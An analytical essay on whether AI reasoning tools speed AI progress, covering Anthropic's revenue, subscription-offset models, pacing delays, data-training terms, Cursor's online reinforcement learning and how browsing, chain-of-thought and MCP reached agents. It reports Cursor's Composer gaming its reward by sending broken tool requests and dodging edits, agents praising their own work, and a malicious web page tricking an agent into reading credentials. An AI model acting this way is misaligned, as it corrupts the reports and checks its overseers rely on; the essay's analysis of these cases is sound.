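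In the twelve months to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, more than 1,900 brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that dependence on a few large customers is not a major issue. A company that spent $10 million a year on Claude to run a literature assistant would be among Anthropic's top few hundred customers, but it would supply only about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and a hundred such companies would supply about 1.5%.

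Dedicated reasoning tools are therefore probably a very small source of funds. But an analyst who asks Claude, a general assistant, to find weaknesses in a memo and then decides what to change is using it for augmentation just as much as someone reading papers in Elicit. People outside the laboratories can't easily tell how much revenue comes from such use, and it could be large. So the complaint about funding applies much more strongly to general-purpose chat and office assistants than to the specialist products that critics and defenders usually argue about.

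Looking only at the customers who spend the most can't show which kind of use drives revenue. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Even if the heaviest spenders run a lot of coding agents, something else may have caused the increase. A bank with ten thousand programmers and a generous budget would probably adopt agents early and also buy more of everything else.

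### Revenue from new models

Kedrosky and Azhar both report that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months. The research that customers pay for therefore produces most of the next half-year's revenue, and Anthropic can't stop training and rely on its existing models. Kedrosky calls this a race against churn, the loss of customers to competitors.

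The figure is weaker evidence of what customers need, because they can switch models easily, as Elicit and GitHub did with Opus 4.5, and often at no extra cost. If every customer preferred the latest model only slightly, nearly all revenue would still move to it within months, even though most of them would have kept paying for the old model if nothing newer had appeared.

Growth rates are better evidence that new models matter. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on a poor run of models, saying that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though seasonal demand may have contributed. Azhar also thinks new models trigger growth. If they are right, customers compare laboratories with each other, and a laboratory that falls behind loses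 business even if its models still do everything its customers want. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI.

The developer of an augmentation product need not take part in this race. If existing models are good enough for the product, as Forethought thinks they are for many reasoning tools, the developer could stay on an older model for as long as Anthropic offered it. The developer's payments would still help fund research, since Anthropic has already paid to train the older model and can spend the margin on the next one. But they would give Anthropic less reason to expect customers to pay for the next model.

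## How much acceleration one product or subscription causes

Some of the money a tool company pays a laboratory would reach the laboratory even if the company didn't exist. The rest is the company's counterfactual share. Suppose the maker of a literature assistant pays Anthropic $10 million a year for Claude and then closes. Customers accounting for $5 million of that spending switch to a rival tool that also runs on Claude. Customers accounting for another $2 million switch to a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. No laboratory receives the remaining $3 million, because those customers go back to reading papers unaided.

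Anthropic has lost $5 million, a counterfactual share of 50%. The frontier labs as a group have lost $3 million, or 30%, because OpenAI gained the other $2 million. The 30% figure is the relevant one for anyone worried about AI progress in general.

Those numbers are invented, and good measurements for reasoning tools are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once, which makes it easy to shift spending between them. But new models differed a lot in whether they took customers from competitors or brought in new ones. So only some spending depends on a particular product being available. Fradkin studied model launches rather than tool closures, and the results can't settle whether 30% is too high or too low.

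### When chips are scarcer than customers

The 30% figure also depends on Anthropic being unable to find another buyer. If customers are waiting for capacity, as they seemed to be when Elicit's users had to wait for Opus 4.5, Anthropic can sell the freed capacity to the next customer in the queue and lose almost nothing. The counterfactual share then stays close to zero until the queue clears.

Anthropic could also give the freed chips to its own researchers, and then closing the tool would speed up AI progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI progress by moving laboratories' chips in the opposite direction, from capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, to customers and safety work. Their example laboratory spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities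 research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

The critics' argument is therefore weaker for a laboratory that has plenty of cash but too few chips, because researchers can't use a chip while it is serving a literature assistant. This effect is probably temporary, since revenue helps the laboratory order more chips, but it can last as long as a data centre takes to build.

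### Dickens's model of a subscription

*How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (Michael Dickens, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify one customer's effect on AI development. Dickens believes that paying a frontier laboratory brings dangerous AI slightly closer. He asks how much a subscriber to a large language model (LLM) service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm.

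In the model, a company's revenue affects its spending indirectly, through its valuation. Dickens takes 7 times revenue as a typical valuation for a startup in 2025, and notes that Anthropic had just raised money at 36 times revenue. He assumes that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation, and that frontier AI companies would spend $66 billion in 2026. He also guesses that spending 10 to 100 times the current $30 million to $100 million a year on safety work would fully offset the harm those companies do.

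Multiplying the ends of those last two ranges gives an offsetting cost of $300 million to $10 billion. The geometric mean, about $1.7 billion, is a sensible central value for a range this wide. The same method gives 10% for the share of valuation raised. These values give the following estimate for a subscription of $20 a month.

| Step | Central value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a year's subscription | | $240 |
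| Convert revenue to valuation | multiply by 7 | $1,680 |
| Convert valuation to extra spending | take 10% | $168 |
| Find its share of the industry's spending | divide by $66 billion | 2.5 billionths |
| Take that share of the offsetting cost | multiply by $1.7 billion | $4.33 |

That is just under 2 cents for each dollar of subscription. Dickens's own model repeatedly samples each input from a range of possible values, and gives a median of 6 cents per dollar and a mean of 87 cents.

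A few very bad cases can raise the mean that far above the median. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely cases, and the right donation is 6 cents per dollar in 93 of them and $11.60 in the other seven. The median is then 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents. Dickens uses the mean, because a small chance of doing a lot of harm still counts, and rounds it up to a dollar. The median is a better guide to what a subscription most likely does.

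The offsetting cost affects the answer most. Raising it from $300 million to $10 billion, with the rest of the table unchanged, raises the donation from 76 cents to $25. Raising the valuation multiple from 7 to 36 brings the donation only to about $22, and varying the share of valuation raised moves it between roughly $2 and $9. Even with every input at the top of its quoted range, the donation is $262, or $1.09 per dollar. A mean of 87 cents per dollar is so close to this that it must depend heavily on values outside the quoted ranges. Dickens calls the offsetting cost the hardest number to estimate and says he has "no clue" what it is.

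Anthropic's two private funding rounds in 2026 raised about 8% and 7% of its valuation, well within his range for that input. His $66 billion figure doesn't quite follow from his assumptions. He counts $63 billion raised by three companies, assumes it will last 18 months, and says they make up half the industry. That comes to $84 billion a year, which would lower every result by about a fifth. The model also leaves out the laboratory's own spending of the $240. Adding that to the $168 from investors raises the donation to about $10.50.

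The weakest step may be the one from revenue to valuation. Anthropic is now a listed company, and Parekh relays a report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news that it would limit how fast it uses AI to improve AI. At that price, 8% is roughly $130 billion, and the rise came without any increase in revenue, so the 7 used for this step is little more than a placeholder.

### The offset debate of 2023

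Dickens was returning to an argument that began when ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription, was a few weeks old. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) planned to spend $480 on it over two years and to give the same amount to two organisations that work on AI risk. He didn't calculate the one-to-one ratio. He wanted to notice his contribution to a shared problem and to show other people, at some cost to himself, that he cared about it. He didn't want people worried about AI to give up the tools, because he thought that would put them at a disadvantage in alignment and policy work.

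A commenter, TheoC, thought the donation would not make up for the subscription. He argued that alignment research was short of ideas and talent more than money, so extra money for an AI lab would speed up AI more than extra money for safety could offset. He considered the subscription "very harmful in expectation" unless the subscriber used ChatGPT for alignment work. The director of one of the two organisations replied that the organisation was short of funds.

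The safety researcher Neel Nanda called the effect negligible. TheoC answered that a tiny share of an enormous catastrophe can still be large. Nanda accepted the principle but compared the subscription with other things the subscriber could do about the catastrophe. He argued that if the danger is ten times worse than people think, the subscription does ten times more harm, but Ladish's job in AI safety also does ten times more good and remains vastly more important. This seems right as a guide to what people should focus on, but it doesn't show that the harm is zero, and it is less useful for judging a company that pays for AI and does no safety work.

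TheoC also said that paying for ChatGPT makes it easier for similar companies to raise capital. On this view, each subscription is evidence that AI can be sold, which also helps laboratories the subscriber never paid. The average effect per subscriber overstates what one more person adds, because investors learn far more from the first hundred thousand subscribers than from the last hundred thousand. If ten million subscribers persuade investors to put an extra $10 billion into AI, for example, the average is $1,000 each, four times the annual fee, but one more subscriber would add less. The argument was strongest in March 2023, when few people had ever paid for a chatbot. Anthropic's revenue is now running at about $68 billion a year, so another subscription adds very little evidence that AI can be sold.

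One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* suggested that product income might have the opposite effect, because a steady supply of it could free a laboratory from impatient venture investors and make it less reckless. Anthropic's history gives this little support so far, since its need for outside capital has grown along with its revenue.

### What a six-week delay does

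A donation in dollars is an odd measure of acceleration, and Anthropic has since provided a case that forecasters could measure in days. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was taking voluntary steps to slow down. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved security and alignment.

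The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true figure is a little higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep testing ideas during the delay and will use what they learn when pretraining starts. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic would use the time and chips for post-training instead.

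Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, which can also be true, because he compares it with the lead one American laboratory has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A difference of six weeks can put a company behind its competitors but barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

Restricting the use of new models in research has a much larger effect in the same forecasts. Amodei has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model. When a tool company closes,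 the laboratory loses a little money but can still use its best models however it likes.

### A product that supplies 0.1% of a training budget

The six-week delay can be used to estimate, very roughly, how much acceleration a fairly large product causes through its payments. Suppose the product supplies 0.1% of Anthropic's training budget. If all customers contribute to that budget in proportion to what they pay, the product's maker spends about $68 million a year on Claude, nearly seven times as much as the company that closed.

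| Assumption | Delay if the product disappears |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trains a new model every six months, and losing 0.1% of the budget makes that take 0.1% longer | 4.4 hours |
| Each day of delay in training delays dangerous capabilities by 6% of a day, as in the six-week case (2.5 days out of 42) | 16 minutes |
| Only 30% of the money is counterfactual | 5 minutes |

The product therefore brings dangerous capabilities forward by about five minutes every six months. The 6% is the most doubtful part of the estimate because it assumes that research continues at full speed. If the lost money would have paid for experiments as well as the training run, and everything slows in proportion, the 6% no longer applies and the estimate becomes 1.3 hours. Adding 70 cents of investors' money for each dollar of revenue, as in the Dickens calculation, raises both figures by 70%.

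Two further assumptions push the estimate up. The calculation assumes that Anthropic determines when a new capability first appears, though OpenAI or Google might reach it first regardless of Anthropic's budget. It also assumes that money limits training, when the limit may be the supply of chips.

The hypothetical research assistant failed the net test earlier because it brought AI forward by half a month. A product would need to be hundreds of times larger than this one to do that in six months through payments alone. If losing a month does 30 points of harm, losing 1.3 hours does about 0.05 points, and a product that passes $68 million a year to a laboratory should be able to do more good than that. Any serious harm would more likely come from usage data or from techniques that also work in agents.

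### Christiano's estimate for human feedback

Between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers. He meant it as a first step towards harder alignment methods. RLHF also helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and some people in AI safety came to regard it as a mistake.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway and that simpler methods worked nearly as well. In a footnote he "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during the years he did it, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

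Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that replaceability was "a huge correction term", and that it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. He expected the public to find out how good language models were no later than the release of GPT-4.

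Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to that. Christiano guessed that never releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at powerful AI, and partly because he feared a race between Microsoft and Google. He had earlier guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up progress only a tenth as much as one spent on research towards general AI.

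These are guesses by two well-informed people, one of whom is judging his own work. But even by Christiano's low estimate, a small group of researchers shifted AI timelines by days, about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay does in the AI Futures Project's model. Their technique mattered far more than the money they spent on it because every laboratory could copy it and use it in every later model. The fees a literature assistant pays for frontier models could not have a comparable effect.

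Christiano also guessed that 2% to 5% more investment in a single year would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. At that rate, the $168 of extra spending in the Dickens calculation would bring it forward by less than a tenth of a second, and a million subscribers would do so by less than a day.

### Many products together, and thresholds

Adding up single products in this way understates their combined effect, because when one literature assistant closes, most of its customers move to another. If all of them closed together, customers would have no other literature assistant to move to. Suppose there are a hundred such companies, each paying the laboratories $10 million a year, and the laboratories would lose 30% of that payment if the company closed alone (its counterfactual share). These separate losses add up to $300 million a year. If all hundred closed and 70% of their customers'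 spending stopped, the laboratories would lose $700 million a year.

That is still only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and on the assumptions used above, losing it would delay progress by between three hours and two days every six months. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from people using Claude as a general chat assistant to reason better, and 70% of that would vanish without this use, the same arithmetic gives a delay of between a day and a half and 25 days. A simple proportion is unreliable for a change that large, since Anthropic would cut other costs or raise money elsewhere. But the critics' complaint about funding starts to matter at this scale, and the makers of specialist tools have little influence over that funding.

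Fundraising can also make the effect of a small payment very uneven. For example, a bank might agree to lend a laboratory $5 billion if its annual revenue reaches a target, and nothing if it falls short. If the laboratory's revenue is equally likely to land anywhere in a $10 billion range around the target, a product that brings in $10 million has a one in a thousand chance of securing the loan, so on average it adds $5 million of lending. A builder who knew that the laboratory was just short of the target would have reason to worry about a much larger effect. Anthropic can now sell shares in whatever amount it needs, so it probably faces fewer all-or-nothing targets than it did when it depended on a few large private rounds.

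## What usage data and task tests give back to general models

Users of AI products supply feedback as well as money. When they accept, edit or reject an answer, they show what a better answer looks like, and a developer can train its next model on that record.

Suppose a literature assistant reports that a medical trial had 120 participants, and the user changes the figure to 112. The product logs the paper, the model's answer and the correction. Before training on the log, a developer removes personal details, duplicates and corrections that look wrong. The developer can then use the correction as an example to train a model to answer 112 when given the paper, or use the user's reaction as a reward, the score in reinforcement learning. If the result goes into a general model, everyone who uses that model gets it, including people who run agents.

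A product has to process the user's text to work, so it can log the user's correction even without permission to train on it. The user's privacy settings or the customer's contract determine whether the log may be used for training.

### Data terms for consumers, businesses and API customers

In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max) to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) gave existing users until October 8 to choose a setting, after which they could not keep using Claude without choosing one. Anthropic stores the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, whereas *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out,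 because the new policy allows training unless the user turns it off.

That rule was still in place in July 2026, when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the clause. Anthropic revised its privacy policy that month, but Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026) highlights other matters, such as how Anthropic uses personal data when Claude acts as an agent. Opting out doesn't remove a user's earlier data from models that Anthropic has already trained or begun to train, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

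GitHub made a similar change for Copilot. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on individual users' prompts, outputs and code snippets unless they opted out. The table compares these terms with those of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

| Account | Can the company train on it? | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
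| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Incognito chats stay out; chats flagged for safety review can still train safety models |
| Claude for Work and the Anthropic API | Not by default | Anthropic may train on conversations that users submit as feedback |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, its owner, but not with outside model providers |
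| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode off | Yes | Cursor may also share prompts with the provider of a model the user selects |
| Cursor with Privacy Mode on | No | Model providers may store data that triggers their abuse detectors |

The details come from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) and its counterpart for business customers, from GitHub, and from Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Terms.Law compares the published terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and considers Anthropic's training defaults the most protective of the three.

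A contract, as well as a default setting, protects API customers' data. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". So a researcher who corrects a summary in Claude Pro may help train the next Claude, while the same correction in a literature assistant built on the API normally stays with the assistant's maker. Anthropic says that consumer data will help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, which are as useful to agents as to people. The complaint about data, like the one about funding, therefore applies much more to general chat assistants than to specialist tools.

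Anthropic may still get training data from businesses through the feedback button in Claude for Work. When an employee rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to the commercial-products version of its *Is my data used for model training?* The organisation's account owner can switch the button off.

Permission to store a customer's data is separate from permission to train on it. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, even for organisations that had agreements under which it stored nothing (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). After working with more than 100 customers, it announced a replacement that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our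 customers*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

### How Cursor trains on its users' responses

Cursor has published unusually specific accounts of how it uses user responses. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Many of its bad suggestions came when nobody could have known what the programmer would do next, so Cursor wanted the model to learn when to suggest nothing.

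In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance averages 0.15, and one with a 10% chance averages −0.15. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing nothing whenever the chance is below 25%.

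Cursor's reinforcement learning needs user responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version don't show how users would react to the new one. Cursor therefore releases an updated version, collects responses and trains again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Training on users' data made the model interrupt less, which is valuable in an editor but probably does little for an agent working alone.

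Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, tests for regressions and releases the new version if the tests go well. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. If 100 in every 1,000 requests had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, about 97 would do so afterwards.

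These gains are modest, and Cursor had to change the rewards along the way to fix two problems. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to open a file. Composer therefore learned to send broken requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later, it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

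If a reasoning tool were trained on user approval, its mistakes would be harder to detect than a coding tool's. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but a researcher may accept a false summary because it matches what they already believe, and the log would not show the mistake.

### From a code editor to a general model

SpaceX now owns Cursor and its models. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* that the $60 billion purchase closed in August 2026. One of those models, Composer 2.5, had started from the downloadable parameters of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

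Cursor's data went into a broader model even before the purchase closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the company trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor showing how developers work with code and agents. Cursor describes it as its first model for more than software engineering, and lists finance and legal work among its uses.

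That data can also influence later models. The developers used Grok 4.5 to generate new example solutions for training Grok 4.6, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*. A person who stopped sharing data after Grok 4.5 could therefore still slightly influence Grok 4.6, through examples that contain none of their code.

Cursor is the clearest case of a product's data feeding a frontier model, but its scale and ownership make it unusual. Suppose a literature assistant has 200,000 monthly users, as Elicit did in 2023, and each exchanges 20,000 tokens a month with it. That would come to 48 billion tokens a year, less than 3% of two trillion, and much of it would be text from papers that a laboratory can get elsewhere. The valuable part, the users' corrections, would be a tiny fraction of the total.

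### Tests that become training targets

A product's maker can also contribute to general models by publishing a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a way to score the answers. If software can do the scoring, a laboratory can use the benchmark as a training environment, where a model attempts the tasks and the score serves as a reward. Cursor's engineers built environments for Grok 4.5 in much the same way. They specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

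In Forethought's case for AI that helps people find the truth, Lukas Finnveden favours benchmarks and datasets partly because they last. People can spend years trying to beat a good benchmark, while a search routine written for one model may be useless with the next. He recommends projects that more computing power won't make redundant and that companies have little reason to pursue. Governments and laboratories can also use a benchmark to see how good an AI system's judgement is. He also proposes having AI write many forecasting questions and later check the outcomes.

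Cursor's experience suggests that many tests won't last that long. It found that old tasks "stop teaching" models once the models can do them easily, so its engineers had to design problems that even frontier models failed. Tests can also leak. An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data and gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, Cursor's coding test. Forecasting is less exposed to both problems, because new events provide new questions and nobody can train a model on next month's answers. A fixed set of evidence reviews, such as the 40 tasks in Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, will probably become less useful over time, as coding tests do.

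The scoring rule affects what a model learns. Forecasts are often graded with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Training on this score therefore rewards calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A coding test that only checks whether a program works doesn't reward expressing uncertainty.

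But anyone who publishes a dataset for training calibrated advisers cannot stop a laboratory from using it to train agents. Grok 4.5's training mix included research papers and other knowledge work, and it produced one general-purpose model. 80,000 Hours warned that a model that learns to forecast well may also plan better. This objection seems right about public tests with automatic scoring, and the makers of such tests should expect laboratories to use them for any purpose.

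This argument is weaker for a test that scores people. Finnveden suggests measuring whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with an AI. This measures H, human capability with tools, fairly directly. It would also be slow and expensive to train on, since each attempt needs a person, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found that the user was the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate. These difficulties make the test less likely to speed up agents, but they also make laboratories less likely to adopt it.

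### How far training on one task carries over

The harm from sharing data and tests depends on transfer, the extent to which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. GitHub found that training on data from Microsoft's employees raised the rate at which users accepted Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, which suggests that transfer between programmers is fairly good.

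Evidence of transfer to more distant tasks is weaker. For Grok 4.5, Cursor added science problems and office work, so it apparently didn't expect coding data to be enough for those fields. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests in its comparison, with clinical reasoning rising from 48.5% to 56.7% and electrical engineering from 53% to 64%. But Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model and a longer training run, so we can't tell from the scores whether practice in one field caused the gains in another.

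The critics care more about transfer in the other direction. Training on corrected evidence reviews would most plausibly make a model better at reading long documents, a skill agents also use. Finnveden expects some of the benefit of such training to come from drawing out knowledge the model already has. If so, less of the benefit should carry over to unrelated tasks. Cursor's results can't test this because they come from coding.

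### What a tool maker can withhold

A company that builds on an API already withholds its users' data by default. It can also withhold its customers' ratings from the laboratory, keep its test questions private and let users block training altogether. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and administrators can stop employees from turning it off (Cursor's *Privacy and data*). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trains its own models on data that users choose to share but says it never passes the data to third parties.

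A data policy can protect users much less after the company changes owners. Cursor's customers once shared data with an independent code editor, and their data now belongs to a group that trains frontier models. According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, in July 2026 Cursor added SpaceXAI to the model providers whose retention policies it tells users to check.

A product maker loses little by keeping its data from a laboratory if it can use the data to improve the product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* restrict this by forbidding customers to use its services to train competing models. A maker can still train a small filter to decide which of Claude's answers to show. Such a filter hardly competes with Claude, and it improves the product without changing the general model. Copilot had a filter of this kind in 2022, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. It used 11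 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%.

If the maker doesn't train on the data either, Cursor's figures suggest it misses out on roughly a quarter fewer rejected suggestions from Tab, in the example above, and a few per cent fewer complaints about Composer. Keeping a test private makes the scores a company reports on it less credible, because outsiders can't check them.

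Withholding usage data can also work against the purpose of a reasoning tool. Laboratories will keep training on consumers' coding sessions whatever the makers of literature assistants do. If the laboratories never receive corrected evidence reviews, their next models may improve more at writing software than at weighing evidence, and people who rely on those models to reason would fall further behind autonomous agents.

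## How techniques built for assistants reach autonomous agents

A company that withholds its users' data from AI labs still can't easily keep a good technique secret, because competitors can see that the product works and often how it works. Web browsing, step-by-step reasoning and connections to outside tools made assistants more useful, and agents now depend on all three.

### Browsing

In 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a fluent answer to almost any question, but readers couldn't easily tell whether the answer was true. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the model a text-only web browser and made it collect references, so the people judging its answers could check the facts without researching the question themselves.

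At each step, the model received the question and the text of the current page, and replied with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software carried out the command and showed the model the result. If the model quoted a passage, the software saved it with the page's title and domain name. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it wrote an answer from the saved quotes.

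GPT-3 couldn't produce these commands in the right format, so the researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and used most of the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

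WebGPT was an assistant to its user, but it already worked like a small agent, in a loop of reading and acting. Later agents kept the loop but needed better memory to run it for longer. WebGPT took at most 100 browsing actions in these tests and had access only to what the software put in its next prompt, whereas current agents summarise their own history and save notes to files. They also write code to filter the output of their tools before reading it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, without this ability and 61.6% with it.

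### Step-by-step reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. Suppose a medical trial enrols 120 people, 15 drop out, and two thirds of the rest recover. A model that answers immediately has to reach 70 in one step. If the prompt leads it to write out its working, it can write 105 first and then take two thirds of that. The user gets a better answer and may be able to spot a mistake in the working.

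This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, became widely known in 2022. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, the writer janus reports having described it in 2020, along with why it works. janus had first used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and spent hours a day finding out what the model could do. This suggests that people playing with an interactive product can discover methods that make models more capable in general. But janus adds that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about the method early on, so any one user or tool probably made little difference to its discovery. janus also doesn't claim that the laboratories learned it from those early users.

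Ought split a literature review into small tasks, such as search, summarisation and classification, and gave each one to a language model. Ought's staff had chosen the steps, so people could understand and check them. Ought wanted developers to supervise these steps instead of training a model on its final results. It argued that the outcomes of long-range forecasts arrive too late to train on, and that a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure.

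An agent needs to choose its own steps, since nobody can write down in advance how to repair an unfamiliar program. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, laboratories used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, largely on problems whose answers software can check. This is close to the training Ought hoped to avoid. Cursor's Composer showed the kind of gaming Ought feared when it learned to send broken requests to escape a penalty. Agents therefore break tasks down, but without most of the human checking that Ought designed the method to support.

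Developers still do some of this work outside the model. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which a planning agent turned a one-sentence request for a video-game maker into a specification with 16 features. A second agent wrote the program in stages, and a third tested it and sent back a list of faults. The engineer used a separate tester because agents tend to praise their own work. A single agent given the same request produced games in which the characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

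Elicit's routine of drafting, criticising and revising has nearly the same structure, though neither company need have copied the other.

### Tool connections

An assistant is more useful if it can read its user's files, calendar or database. Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pair of assistant and data source, so five assistants and twenty sources need a hundred connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. With it, developers write one piece of software for each assistant and one for each source, or 25 in all.

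A server, the software attached to a data source, sends the assistant a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it expects. The model chooses a tool and writes a request in the right format. The assistant's software passes the request to the server and gives the model the result. In a desktop assistant, the user can approve or refuse the request before the software passes it on.

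An agent working overnight runs code it wrote itself, and a malicious web page could trick it into reading login details stored on the same machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps those details in a vault the agent's code can't reach. When the agent needs to use an MCP tool, a separate program fetches the details and makes the call. The agent also has nobody to ask whether a command is safe. Claude Code has a mode in which a second copy of Claude judges this in the user's place.

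Agents now use MCP for work unlike typical assistant tasks such as checking a user's calendar. For example, the tester in the video-game system used it to control a web browser and click through the finished program.

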